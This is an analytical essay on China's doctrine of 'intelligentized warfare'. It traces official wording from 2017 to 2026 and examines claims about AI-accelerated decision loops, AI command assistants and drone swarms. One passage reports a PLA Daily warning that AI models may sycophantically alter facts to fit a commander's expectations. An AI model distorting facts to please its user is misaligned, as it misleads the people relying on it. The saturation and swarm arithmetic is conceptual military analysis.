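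Yatsuzuka found that the phrase "intelligentized warfare" began to appear in Chinese journals and newspapers around 2017, and that discussion of an intelligentized military suddenly became active after Xi's speech. The surge of articles in 2018 and 2019 is therefore weaker evidence that their authors had concluded for themselves that AI would transform war. Some no doubt had, but others were explaining and supporting a new phrase from the top leader, as PLA authors normally do.

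### The 2019 white paper

In July 2019 the government applied the word to war in the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era*. The change from 2015 was an added clause that placed intelligentized warfare "on the horizon". The Chinese clause is slightly stronger than the English suggests, and Yatsuzuka's Japanese version of the NIDS commentary renders it as the first signs being visible. The official English of 2019 omits the word "accelerating", which the 2015 English used for the move to informatized warfare, but a more literal translation in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* keeps it, so the omission does not show that the move had slowed.

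In the same passage, the State Council wrote that the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization", urgently needs more informatization and "still lags far behind" the world's leading militaries. It also warned of "technology surprise" and a widening technological generation gap. It presented AI as a technology that armed forces around the world were adopting, and as a reason for China to hurry.

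The white paper repeated Xi's 2017 call to speed up military intelligentization and gave the PLA a separate task, the "integrated development of mechanization and informationization". So in 2019 official policy treated the two older processes as one programme, and AI as an addition to it. The deadline for completing mechanization was still 2020, and intelligentization still had no deadline.

The name of the strategic guidelines also changed in 2019, from "in the new situation", the 2015 wording, to "for a new era". Yatsuzuka noticed the new name in *PLA Daily* from about January 2019 and inferred that the CMC had adopted a new strategy around then, one that "seems to be a military strategy with intelligent warfare in mind". The timing of the new name supports the first inference better than the second. The State Council published the new basic point in 2015, but its 2019 section on the guidelines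 gave none and asked the PLA only to adapt to "new developments in modern warfare". Outsiders therefore had little reason to think that the form of warfare in the guidelines had changed too.

Yatsuzuka also expected the central role in intelligentized warfare to go to the Strategic Support Force, created at the end of 2015 to handle space, cyber and electronic operations. Xi dissolved it in April 2024 and divided its work among three smaller forces. The official documents had assigned intelligentization to the whole PLA, and no single service has since taken primary responsibility for it.

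### *The Science of Military Strategy* in 2020

A new edition of the NDU's textbook for senior officers appeared in 2020, with Xiao Tianliang as chief editor. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls it "a decisive doctrinal turn" that made intelligentized warfare "the dominant paradigm of future conflict" and established AI, autonomy, big data and operations in the cognitive domain as essential to Chinese strategy. Mayer argues that the new edition replaced informatization, which had shaped PLA thought since the 1990s, with the idea that war now depends on using machine intelligence to make better decisions than the enemy.

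This is partly persuasive, because a textbook turns a phrase from a speech into something officers have to learn. "Codifying", the word in Mayer's title, describes that well. The textbook also gives reasons for taking the subject seriously. According to Puranen and Kukkola, it describes how US forces steadily increased their use of drones after invading Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, until drones carried out a third of American strikes.

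The claim of a "decisive doctrinal turn" is much harder to defend. *The Science of Military Strategy* is not doctrine, and the NDU was following the leadership, since by 2020 Xi had already ordered the PLA to speed up intelligentization and the State Council had already written of intelligentized warfare. To show that the textbook had turned, Mayer would also need to compare the new edition with those of 2015 and 2017, but he makes no such comparison and quotes no passage on AI from the new edition. Some of his evidence is about other things, such as a 2024 article he cites to show that Chinese officers see AGI as an extension of intelligentization.

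Puranen and Kukkola, by contrast, list the same textbook with the 2019 white paper among the official sources that place the present only in the earliest phase of intelligentization. This is compatible with Mayer's claim about future conflict, since a textbook can teach officers that AI will dominate war, but only in the distant future. Mayer calls the new thinking a "doctrinal bet" and doubts that it will soon give China a decisive edge, because American export controls restrict China's supply of advanced chips and the PLA still has organisational and technical problems to solve.

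### The 2022 Party congress

Xi's report to the 20th Party congress in October 2022 changed the wording in three places. In the official English in China Daily's *Party maps out path to progress*, the PLA is to:

- continue its integrated development through mechanization, informatization and "the application of smart technologies"
- study the characteristics and laws of "informatized and intelligent warfare"
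- speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities"

The first item adds AI to a programme that in 2019 had combined only mechanization and informatization. The change mattered for an army that had entered the decade with much old equipment, because it could now fit AI to existing units before they were fully informatized. The Diplomat (2022) similarly interpreted the report as a call to use AI to advance mechanization and informatization, and judged that most military uses of AI were still at an early stage.

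The second item was the first mention of intelligentized warfare in a Party congress report, but it is hard to interpret. The Chinese phrase, 信息化智能化战争, puts the two adjectives side by side with no "and", so it could mean two forms of warfare or a single war with the features of both. That ambiguity suited a military whose theorists disagreed about whether intelligentized warfare was a new form or the last stage of the old one. The instruction to study the laws of such warfare also implies that the leadership did not think they were fully understood.

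The third item is the most concrete. In 2017 Xi had asked for faster intelligentization in general, but now he named a kind of force to build. For this reason, The Strategist's *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* found the report "much more specific" than the 2019 white paper. It also linked the wording to China's large effort to train drone pilots, though drones steered by remote control are unmanned but not necessarily intelligent.

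*People's Navy*, the navy's newspaper, then ran a series explaining the characteristics of intelligentized warfare and Xi's call for unmanned forces. The US Naval War College published an English translation of one article, by Zhao Xiangang and Su Yanqin, in *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su 2024). The translation uses "unmanned intelligent combat forces", where the official English version of the congress report has "capabilities". "Forces" is the more natural translation, and it implies a larger commitment, since forces need units, crews, bases and commanders as well as machines.

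The congress report also called for "new military strategic guidance", but Xi did not explain what would be new about it. The call fits the Pentagon's belief that the CMC probably began a smaller revision of the guidelines in late 2022.

### The white papers of 2025 and the plan for 2026 to 2030

The State Council published two white papers in 2025 that touched on defense, one on national security in May and one on arms control in November. Neither replaced the 2019 paper as the government's general account of how war is changing. In December 2025, Puranen and Kukkola still treated the 2015 and 2019 papers as China's two most recent public statements of military strategy.

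China's fifteenth five-year plan covers 2026 to 2030. The Party has set modernization goals for the PLA to meet by its centenary in August 2027, which falls within this period, and by 2035. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 Xi addressed the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, and called for the PLA to meet its centenary goals and make "decisive progress" towards those for 2035 during the plan period.

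The meeting was a study session, at which Sun Zheng of the CMC's strategic planning office gave a lecture before Xi spoke. In Xinhua's Chinese report, Xi's instruction on AI has three parts:

- strengthen the military use of unmanned intelligent technologies (加强无人智能技术军事应用)
- deepen the building and use of the network information system (深化网络信息体系建设运用)
- gradually build an intelligentized military system (逐步构建智能化军事体系)

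The last part is broader than anything in the congress reports of 2017 and 2022. A "military system" (军事体系) covers the operational system and can also include organisation, training, logistics and administration. Xi was therefore describing the result of military intelligentization, an army with AI in all its parts, rather than announcing that a new form of war had begun.

The word "gradually" is also new. In the earlier reports, Xi had asked the PLA to "speed up". The change may reflect doubts about how fast the PLA can absorb the technology. When Xi spoke, purges had left the CMC with two members, and in the same speech he demanded stricter supervision of major projects and assurance of their quality and integrity. A simpler explanation is that a whole military system takes longer to build than a drone force. The published reports do not show which reason mattered more to Xi, but if he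 had expected AI to transform war within a few years, he would have had reason to choose a more urgent word.

Xi has consistently mentioned AI alongside the PLA's networks. In 2017 he mentioned military intelligentization just before joint operations based on the network information system. In 2022 he listed the network after unmanned forces, and in 2026 he named it as one of the means of building the intelligentized system. The pairing makes technical sense because AI needs the data that networks carry. It also means that an officer who carries out Xi's instructions on AI will spend much of the time on unfinished work from informatized warfare.

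### Whether the official form of warfare has changed

Puranen and Kukkola have the stronger case on the present form of warfare, which they say the guidelines still define as informatized. However, their account of the guidelines relies on a 2023 study by Joel Wuthnow and Taylor Fravel, which is better evidence for the 2019 guidelines than for any later revision. If the CMC revised the guidelines after the 2022 congress, it has not published the result, so outsiders cannot use a newer version to settle the question.

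No newer textbook settles the question either. Studies by Mayer and by Puranen and Kukkola in late 2025 still used the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. The best recent evidence is less direct. In July 2026 Xi spoke of an intelligentized system as something still to build, and in November an expert who had worked on the PLA's new glossary said that the glossary would serve joint operations under "informatized conditions". The CMC's own newspaper printed that phrase, which would have been odd if the CMC had secretly made intelligentized warfare the prevailing form.

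The guidelines' omission is not evidence that the leadership doubts the importance of AI. The basic point did not fully incorporate informatized warfare until 2015, more than twenty years after the PLA had concluded from the Gulf War that it was important. In 2026, only nine years had passed since Xi called for faster military intelligentization.

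## Faster decisions through data, algorithms and computing power

Chinese military writers use the term "winning mechanism" (制胜机理) for what causes one side to win in a given form of warfare. PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) ("A brief analysis of how AI adds power") opens by claiming that AI is changing winning mechanisms in an unprecedented way. The simplest mechanism these writers describe is speed: the army that completes its OODA loop first keeps the initiative.

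### From sensors to strikes

Norinco, a Chinese arms manufacturer, makes an Intelligent Precision Strike System that carries out the whole sequence on a small scale. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes a PLA exercise in which the system sent out drones and used their live data to model the battlefield and track targets. It then devised strike plans, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. Without such a system, drone crews report what they see, intelligence staff compare the reports, and other officers choose a weapon and calculate how to aim it. Each handover takes time, and the system saves time mostly by removing handovers.

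*PLA Daily* published a good statement of the general theory on 11 February 2020. In it, Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng (2020), in *打造未来作战优势链路* ("Building a superior chain for future operations"), argue that the PLA needs advantages in data, computing power (算力) and algorithms to speed up a joint force's OODA loop. They add a fourth advantage, in the systems that control weapons, and the four correspond closely to the stages of the loop:

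| Advantage | Stage | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Observe | Satellites, drones, underwater sensors and electronic reconnaissance cover every domain and use a common time and position reference |
| Computing power | Orient | Cloud systems connect isolated reports, recognise targets and forecast what will happen next |
| Algorithms | Decide | Programs look for hidden relationships in the data and learn to plan through simulated combat |
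| Weapon control | Act | Weapons receive routes and strike plans beforehand or in flight, and correct their aim at moving targets |

Li and Zhao write that informatized operations have people in the loop, while intelligentized operations have "data in the loop", so the two sides would first compete for control of data. Machines would do most of the cleaning, searching and pattern recognition, with people assisting them. Li and Zhao still describe the planning software as an aid to decisions, although "data in the loop" could suggest that people are removed altogether.

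Their division of labour is too neat, because computing power and algorithms matter at every stage and can partly replace each other. Suppose a planner must assign one of five types of weapon to each of 20 targets. There are 5²⁰ possible plans, or about 95 trillion. Checking them all would take about three years at a million plans a second, or a little over a day at a billion a second. A good algorithm can find a nearly optimal plan in seconds by ignoring most of the possibilities. Computing power then determines how often the staff can repeat the calculation as targets move.

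Chinese developers are building software to support targeting decisions. Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) describes an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources. Other developers have worked on earlier stages of the process. In *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026), researchers tell the *South China Morning Post* that an AI "brain plus tool army" for satellite targeting cuts analysis time and gets past obstacles without human help.

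China's military researchers have relied partly on American technology for algorithms. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This method can transfer general skills such as summarising reports or writing plans, but not data such as the locations of an enemy's radars or records of how Chinese units perform under fire.

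Data may be the hardest of the three advantages for the PLA to acquire. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined Chinese experts' doubts about how the PLA collects, manages and analyses military data, about its high-end sensors, and about whether it could maintain communications in an intense conflict. A 2026 Chinese paper, *指控领域数据中台的大语言模型应用设计* ("Designing large language model applications for command data platforms"), found that platforms pooling command data still gave only limited help in making decisions efficiently. It proposed using a language model to turn the fragmented data into information commanders could use.

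The PLA also has little recent combat data. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argues that China has turned to AI, detailed wargames and predictive models as a substitute for direct experience (FPRI, 2025). A program can play through far more simulated battles than an officer could fight, but it learns the simulation's assumptions. If simulated enemy crews always switch on their radars when aircraft approach, the program will learn tactics that fail against crews who wait.

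Li and Zhao's goal is to trap the enemy in an endless loop of observing and orienting. For example, an enemy staff detects a missile brigade, works out where it is heading and starts to plan an attack. Before the staff can decide, the brigade fires and disperses, so the staff has to start looking again. The enemy may have excellent officers and plenty of weapons, but it never gets to use them.

### Intelligence supremacy

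Li and Zhao call intelligence supremacy (制智权) the "key support" for this chain but do not define it. The term means superiority in perceiving, judging and deciding, by people and machines together. "Intelligence" here means the ability to think. Chinese uses a different word (情报) for secret information about an enemy.

The term follows the pattern of the older Chinese terms for control of the air (制空权), the sea (制海权) and information (制信息权). Air supremacy lets a force fly where it needs to and stop the enemy from doing so, and sea supremacy does the same for ships. Information supremacy lets an army collect, send and use information while preventing its opponent from doing so. Intelligence supremacy concerns what happens after the information arrives. For example, two armies might watch the same fifty ships leave port, but only one might recognise in time that most of them are decoys.

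PLA theorists already ranked control of information above control of the air and sea, and some now rank intelligence above information. Huang Yusen wrote in a March 2021 *PLA Daily* essay that intelligence would matter more than firepower, mobility or information, and that computation would be the leading force in war.

The case for this order is weaker than the case for putting information first. An air force without working radars or radios will struggle to control the sky, whereas an army without superior AI can still use information well if its staff are good. Intelligence also depends on information, because jamming or destroying the links leaves even excellent software with nothing to analyse. The new term makes most sense as a further goal alongside control of information.

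Intelligence supremacy is also harder to identify than control of the air or sea. Observers can count the aircraft that fly and the ships that get through, but the outcome of a battle doesn't reliably show which side made better decisions, because luck also plays a part. In PLA Daily in May 2021, Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu described a contest of knowledge and intellect that included each side's understanding of the environment and the enemy, its analysis, its decisions and even its will. Almost any defeat could count as a failure in one of these. Speed is easier to measure, which may explain why Chinese writers so often use it as evidence.

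### What the loop times measure

The best-known figures in this debate are the loop times in the same article by Li Shihua and colleagues, which imply a 432-fold cut between 1991 and 2003. Most of this change came early:

| Period | Change in loop time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 1999 | About 3 days to about 3 hours | 24-fold |
| 1999 to 2001 | About 3 hours to 19 minutes | About 9.5-fold |
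| 2001 to 2003 | 19 minutes to 10 minutes | 1.9-fold |

The figure of 432 is too precise, since the starting point is only "about" 3 days. If the true figure for 1991 was two and a half days, the reduction was 360-fold. The entry for Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 has no number, so the calculation can't include it.

Li Shihua and colleagues cite no source for the times and do not say when timing started or stopped. The 2020 entry refers to drones that find and strike a target almost simultaneously, which suggests that it measures the time from detection to strike. That measure leaves out the time commanders spent deciding where to send the drones, what to attack next and whether the campaign was working.

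In March 2021, Hao Fei, Shao Huiwen and Wang Lili distinguished in PLA Daily between a small OODA loop that a single intelligent weapon completes by itself and a larger one that connects sensors and weapons across the whole battlefield. They also discussed "shooter-to-target" time, which hypersonic weapons would shorten. A faster missile reduces that time even if officers and computers take just as long to make decisions.

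The other entries may also measure different things. In 1991 the American-led coalition needed about three days to plan and carry out each daily programme of air attacks, close to the Chinese figure for the Gulf War. On 7 April 2003 an American B-1 bomber attacked a building in Baghdad about 12 minutes after its crew received the coordinates. The resemblance does not prove that the Chinese figures came from these cases, but comparing a planning cycle for hundreds of aircraft with one urgent attack would greatly exaggerate how much faster decisions had become.

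A full loop also includes finding out whether the attack worked. Hao and colleagues end their sequence for precision attacks with a damage assessment. On the same newspaper page as Li and Zhao's essay, Wang Dongnan pointed out that American forces in Iraq worked hard to assess their strikes quickly, even though they used precision weapons. If a strike takes ten minutes but the assessment takes six hours, a commander may have to wait those six hours to learn whether to attack again.

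The figures are plausible evidence that armies became much faster at striking individual targets between 1991 and 2003, but poor evidence that whole campaigns sped up at a similar rate. In 2003, American-led ground forces still took about three weeks to reach and capture Baghdad.

### AI for the commander

Calls to speed up the commander's part of the loop became more specific in 2026. In July, *PLA Daily* published *推动智能化指挥控制能力跃升* ("Promoting a leap in intelligentized command and control"), which calls command a key part of the operational system and argues that the intelligent age requires a form of command to match. *China Military Science* then ran two articles on AI for commanders. Bloomberg reported on them in August, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA carried the report in *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026) ("Chinese military theorists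 outline the role of AI in the wars of the future").

The major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University argues that the PLA should collect huge amounts of combat data and use big-data analysis to display the situation in real time. Algorithms should then produce the best plans, and AI should automate decisions as events unfold. This summary of the argument comes from Sizov (2026), *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* ("The Chinese military confirms the leading role of AI in future wars"), a fuller version of the InternetUA report. InternetUA spells the general's name Чжу Сяоцянь, which corresponds to Zhu Xiaoqian in pinyin, though the original characters would be needed to confirm it.

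Zhu's scheme is close to Li and Zhao's from six years earlier, but it goes further on automation and places cognitive warfare, rather than physical combat, at the centre of advanced combat power. Zhu wants people and machines to work together to keep an advantage in awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. The general also argues that technological self-reliance and concentrated investment in a few weapons could bring China large strategic gains at fairly low cost. That may be true of some missiles, but the argument is weaker for the computing power that Zhu's command system needs. According to Bloomberg, at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military have tried to obtain advanced chips from the American company Nvidia.

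Researchers from the same university and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) wrote the other article. They proposed using algorithms and big data to help commanders process information and develop plans, with people and machines making decisions together. Both articles favour faster command, but an officer could follow the second without letting a computer decide anything. As the head of a university that specialises in communications and command, Zhu also has professional reasons to favour investment in those fields.

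An NUDT team also tested an AI staff assistant. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports that Huang Bo led the work and published it in March in *Command Control & Simulation*. The assistant uses large language models to combine incoming reports, pick out the main threats and tell a battalion commander what information is missing. The test simulated an amphibious landing and involved five experts who had studied amphibious warfare and served for an average of 12 years. CW Pakistan reports that the command team acted 43 per cent faster "than before", and that the assistant recalled vital data with over 90 per cent accuracy under simulated jamming.

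The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports instead that the AI made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders. This implies a different experiment, one that tests whether software might replace people rather than whether an assistant makes a team faster. If the same experts did the task first without the assistant and then with it, some of the team's gain could also have come from practice.

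"43 per cent faster" is also ambiguous. It may mean that decisions took 43 per cent less time, or that the team made 43 per cent more decisions per hour, which would cut the time for each by only 30 per cent. Even the larger saving would shorten a battalion's whole loop only modestly if its troops moved slowly. If the staff needed one hour to decide and the troops five hours to move and attack, the assistant would save about 26 minutes out of six hours, or 7 per cent.

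The test also involved only five experts and one type of operation, and the developers ran it. The published accounts report speed and recall but not whether the assistant led to better plans or fewer simulated casualties. Good recall under jamming is useful, but computers are good at remembering stored messages, and recall does not make up for new messages that never arrive.

It is also unclear whether the PLA has deployed the assistant. The *South China Morning Post*, in *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, wrote only that the military had "reportedly deployed" it. CW Pakistan says the developers had built it into a command platform for battalions, which could describe a working prototype rather than equipment in regular use. An earlier *Post* report based on a paper from the same journal was disputed. In January 2024 the newspaper reported that a PLA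 laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, and shares in Baidu, which makes one of them, fell 11.5 per cent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* rejected the supposed link with the PLA and noted that the journal belongs to an institute of the state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation.

The best support for the speed argument comes from Ukraine. In *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* ("AI is reshaping the command support system of modern war"), Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu (2026) of the NDU describe Delta, a Ukrainian system that merges data from drones, satellites and open sources into one picture. A newer program, Marichka, compares forces, estimates losses and draws up several courses of action. Li and Ji write that this has shortened planning for brigades and regiments, while commanders still choose the targets, the timing and the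 forces. They also repeat reports that ten Ukrainian drone operators using Delta defeated two NATO battalions in 2025, but this was in an exercise, and the result may owe as much to the drones and the operators' combat experience as to Delta.

### When speed stops helping

A faster decision loop is useful only if it produces sound decisions. The B-1 crew over Baghdad attacked because American intelligence indicated that Saddam Hussein was in the building. The bombs hit the target, but Saddam survived and civilians died. A slower decision might have given someone time to check the intelligence.

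Li and Ji warn that when algorithms assess the results of attacks, their speed makes a misjudgement more damaging. A false report might once have misled one analyst, but an automated system can send it to every headquarters within seconds and base dozens of strike plans on it. An enemy could exploit this by deliberately feeding the system false data.

Language models can introduce errors of their own. *类ChatGPT赋能指挥控制的情报提升和情报局限* ("Intelligence gains and limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command and control"), a Chinese study, concludes that such tools could greatly improve a commander's information but that their limits could lead to catastrophe. In June 2026 *PLA Daily* described a more specific "severe threat", that AI models may alter facts to suit a user's biases (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). For example, a commander who expects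 an attack from the north may get quick confirmation from the assistant and skip the reconnaissance that would have revealed an attack from the east.

Treating the OODA loop as a race can neglect the quality of the commander's judgement. Li and Zhao translate Boyd's "orient" as 调整, which usually means "adjust". Boyd meant how people interpret events through their experience, their culture and new information, and he considered this the most important part of the loop. Software can speed up an adjustment much more reliably than it can correct a commander's mistaken idea of what the enemy wants. On the same page as the loop times, Liu Yuanyuan recommended an older cycle from Mao's military thought, in which a commander reconnoitres and thinks, studies and judges, decides and plans, and then checks and changes. The last step gives the commander a chance to notice that the original judgement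 was wrong.

Speed also loses much of its value when the enemy can hide and wait. In another essay on that page, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao wrote that the Yugoslav army used mountains and forests so well in 1999 that it kept more than 80 per cent of its strength through 78 days of NATO bombing. At Li Shihua and colleagues' figure of about 3 hours per loop, NATO had time for 624 loops. Lu and Liu give no source for the 80 per cent, but if it is even roughly right, NATO's faster loop did little to help it find an army that could stay hidden. Yugoslavia still withdrew from Kosovo, because NATO prevailed through sustained pressure on the country and its government without having to destroy most of that army.

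A hidden force eventually has to move or fire, and then speed matters again. Lu and Liu therefore advise troops to disperse before the enemy can complete one loop. Suppose a missile crew needs 15 minutes to fire and drive back into a tunnel. An attacker who takes 19 minutes will arrive too late, but one who takes 10 can catch the launcher in the open. Cutting that time from 10 minutes to 5 would make little difference against this crew, though it could matter against a quicker one.

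A *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that military researchers fear American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). They evidently do not assume that hiding the missiles will always protect them from faster detection.

In a crisis, Washington and Beijing might both gain more from waiting than from acting first. If a patrol aircraft disappears over the South China Sea, an AI system may recommend a response within a minute, while a search may take a day to show that the aircraft crashed by accident. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, expects a greater risk of escalation if the PLA adopts AI-enabled command, because outsiders would understand less about how it makes decisions and what data it uses. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish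 List* recommends that the two governments hold talks on these systems to reduce the chance of miscalculation.

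## Unmanned forces and swarms

Chinese military writers describe a second winning mechanism, in which cheap autonomous machines replace people at the front and an army wins partly by having more machines than its enemy can stop. Li Fenglei of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, called this "machine-led warfare" in 2018. In Iida's summary of Li's account, people withdraw to the rear to set strategy and run the campaign, while machines fight.

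Recent wars have made unmanned warfare look less speculative. *无人机作战技术加速演进* (2026) ("Drone combat technology is evolving faster"), from the PLA's news website, argues that drones are no longer limited to a supporting role in reconnaissance. It cites their use in Nagorno-Karabakh, against armoured vehicles in Ukraine, and in attacks that tied down fleets in the Red Sea.

### Why machines might dominate

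The main reason for using unmanned forces is cost. A drone needs no pressurised cockpit or life support, and its operator needs less training than a pilot. Chinese authors add, according to Puranen and Kukkola, that a fully autonomous machine needs no operator training because an army can copy the software into each new machine. Machines can also withstand pressure, radiation and acceleration that would kill a pilot, and they feel no fear, tiredness or anger.

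Drones that run the same software share its flaws as well as its skills, so a decoy that fools one may fool all of them. Machines don't tire, but they run out of fuel or battery power, and the small quadcopters common in Ukraine usually fly for less than an hour. Longer range, better sensors and protection against jamming raise a drone's price.

In April 2023, PLA Daily admitted that unmanned platforms were still too weak for a fast, hard-fought battle and had little intelligence or autonomy. It recommended pairing them with crewed platforms and giving drones about the same speed, altitude and manoeuvrability as the aircraft they accompany. That advice weakens the cost argument for drones, because a drone that can keep up with a fighter is much more expensive than one that can't.

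One Chinese observer, cited by Puranen and Kukkola, expected unmanned systems to make up 60 per cent of American forces by 2030. That figure means little unless the reader knows what it counts. An army with 100 tanks and 900 quadcopters is 90 per cent unmanned by number, but the tanks still account for most of its cost and firepower.

### Lone machines, hidden machines, swarms and mother ships

In the articles they surveyed, Pollpeter and Kerrigan found four named types of unmanned operation. The least discussed was the "intrusive lone wolf" (侵入式独狼作战), a single machine that operates independently. Tiny drones would suit this role. A February 2020 *PLA Daily* article described by Iida proposed using them to assassinate people with small explosive charges, eavesdrop inside command posts and scout buildings.

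In a "Trojan horse" operation (木马式作战), a machine moves secretly to a position near its target and waits. One author suggested placing such machines in the deep sea or deep space, close to important targets or chokepoints. The idea is still current. *关注无人精确毁伤作战* ("Focus on unmanned precision-destruction operations"), a 2026 *PLA Daily* essay by Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng, calls for "concealed pre-positioning at sea". An underwater vehicle on the seabed outside a naval base could attack ships as they left, giving much less warning than a missile fired from a distant coast. But its batteries would have to last for weeks or months, and since radio barely penetrates seawater, its owner might be unable to signal to it that a crisis had ended.

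The killing of the Iranian nuclear physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 combined both types, because the attackers hid a single machine gun in a truck by the road. Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong (2021), in *矛与盾的角力与争锋* ("The contest between spear and shield"), cite it as proof of how stealthy and precise intelligent unmanned weapons can be. Later press accounts said an operator fired the gun remotely, with software correcting for the delay, so the weapon was less autonomous than Yang and Gao implied.

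Swarms (蜂群式作战) receive the most attention. Luo Hailong, Wu Jian and Wang Xin (2019), in *无人机蜂群作战的几点思考* ("Some thoughts on drone swarm operations"), define a swarm attack as one in which many small, cheap drones travel quickly to a target area by various means and attack together. They served in a PLA unit and wanted the PLA to study swarms because better air defences had made large, expensive drones less likely to get through and survive.

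Coordination distinguishes a swarm from a crowd of drones. According to a July 2019 *PLA Daily* article, also in Iida's survey, the machines must organise themselves, adapt and communicate with one another. If ten drones are searching ten areas and the enemy shoots one down, the other nine divide up its area without waiting for an order.

The fourth type, the "mother ship swarm" (母舰蜂群集群作战), addresses the usually short range of small drones. A larger platform carries the drones close to the target, releases them and commands them. The enemy has a strong reason to attack the mother ship first, since sinking it before the release destroys every drone on board.

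### How numbers become quality

Yang and Gao write that a swarm turns a change in quantity into a change in quality and so tips the balance of a war. Wang and Yan repeated the idea in October 2026, adding that a swarm needs intelligent coordination as well as numbers. The wording comes from Marxist philosophy, in which small changes in amount eventually produce a change in kind.

Saturation is the simplest way this could happen in battle. Suppose 100 drones attack a base that has 60 interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of destroying its target. If the defenders fire one interceptor at each of 60 drones, they destroy about 48, and about 52 get through. If the attacker sends 200 drones instead, about 152 get through. Doubling the attack nearly triples the number that get through, because the defenders have no interceptors left for the additional drones.

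The next table varies the hit rate and the number of interceptors. The figures for 150 interceptors assume that the defenders have time to see which drones survived and fire at them again.

| Chance of a hit | Drones that get past 60 interceptors | Drones that get past 150 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 52 | Almost none |
| 0.9 | 46 | Almost none |

With only 60 interceptors, the defenders can't save the base by improving their accuracy, since 40 drones would get through even if every shot hit. Saturation fails when the defenders have plenty of accurate interceptors and enough time to use them. An attacker can deny them that time by making all the drones arrive at once.

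The share of drones that air defences stop varies widely in published reports. In a PLA air-defence exercise described in EurAsian Times' *'Top Dog' In Drone Warfare, China's PLA Misses 60% Of Targets*, the defenders stopped about 40 per cent of a swarm, and one participant said that gunners easily lost sight of such small, fast targets. Chinese engineers led by Bi Wenhao started from reports that air defences had neutralised about 90 per cent of Russia's drones in Ukraine. According to Asia Times, they proposed fitting drones with small rocket boosters so they could turn sharply in the last seconds before an interceptor arrives. Both percentages are shares of drones stopped, not hit rates per shot.

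The price of an interceptor determines whether the defenders can afford 150 of them. Suppose each drone costs $20,000 and each interceptor $1 million. At a hit rate of 0.8, the defenders spend an average of $1.25 million to destroy each drone. To spend no more per drone than the attacker, they would need interceptors that cost at most $16,000, or $8,000 if the hit rate were 0.4. A small interceptor drone might meet that price, but a large air-defence missile never will.

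Cost can also favour the defender. Yang and Gao put the price of an American Predator drone at about $3 million, so a defender who shoots one down with the same $1 million interceptor spends less than the attacker loses. The attacker's advantage also shrinks if the drones that get through carry too little explosive to damage a ship or a concrete shelter. But an attacker can use machines it has already paid for. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, mentions reports that China had converted old aircraft to fly without pilots, perhaps to overwhelm Taiwan's air defences.

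*Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) describes a March 2026 *PLA Daily* essay that based its case for larger numbers on Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War. Under this law, a force's fighting strength equals the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If 100 machines fight 50 identical ones, the larger side destroys the smaller and has about 87 left, because 100² − 50² = 7,500 and the square root of 7,500 is about 87. The smaller side's machines would each have to be four times as effective to make the fight equal.

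The law fits many attack drones poorly because it assumes that every surviving unit keeps firing and can reach any enemy, whereas a drone that explodes on its target fights only once. It fits reusable armed drones better. The essay's formula is less convincing than its practical conditions for winning by quantity, which are low costs, mass production and enough logistics to keep units supplied.

Numbers can also make a force harder to break. Wang and Yan want to replace the "kill chain", a fixed sequence from sensor to weapon, with a "kill web" in which any sensor can work with any weapon. If three scout drones, three relay drones and three attack drones are organised as three separate chains, an enemy can break every chain by destroying one scout, one relay and one attacker, each from a different chain. In a web, the two surviving drones of each kind could still combine in eight ways (2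 × 2 × 2). The web depends on communications, though, so effective jamming could stop even undamaged drones from working together.

### Mass attrition or smaller units

Chinese writers disagree about how intelligentized warfare will affect the size of armies. In the Party newspaper *Study Times* in August 2018, Tao Liang predicted "wars of attrition of swarms", in which thousands of cheap machines would exhaust an enemy's expensive defences. Li Minghai argued in April 2019 that AI would make each unit so effective that an army would need fewer units. In his view, small groups of machines, or of people and machines, could operate across several domains and anywhere in the world.

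Part of the disagreement arises because the authors are counting different things. Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming (2026), in *多国动作频频，无人作战力量强势崛起* ("Unmanned forces rise rapidly as many countries act"), mention a Swedish exercise in which one soldier controlled 100 drones, which is a very small unit if counted in people and a large one if counted in machines. Jia and Wang similarly expected cheaper unmanned units to make decentralised forces possible, and thought such forces would survive better.

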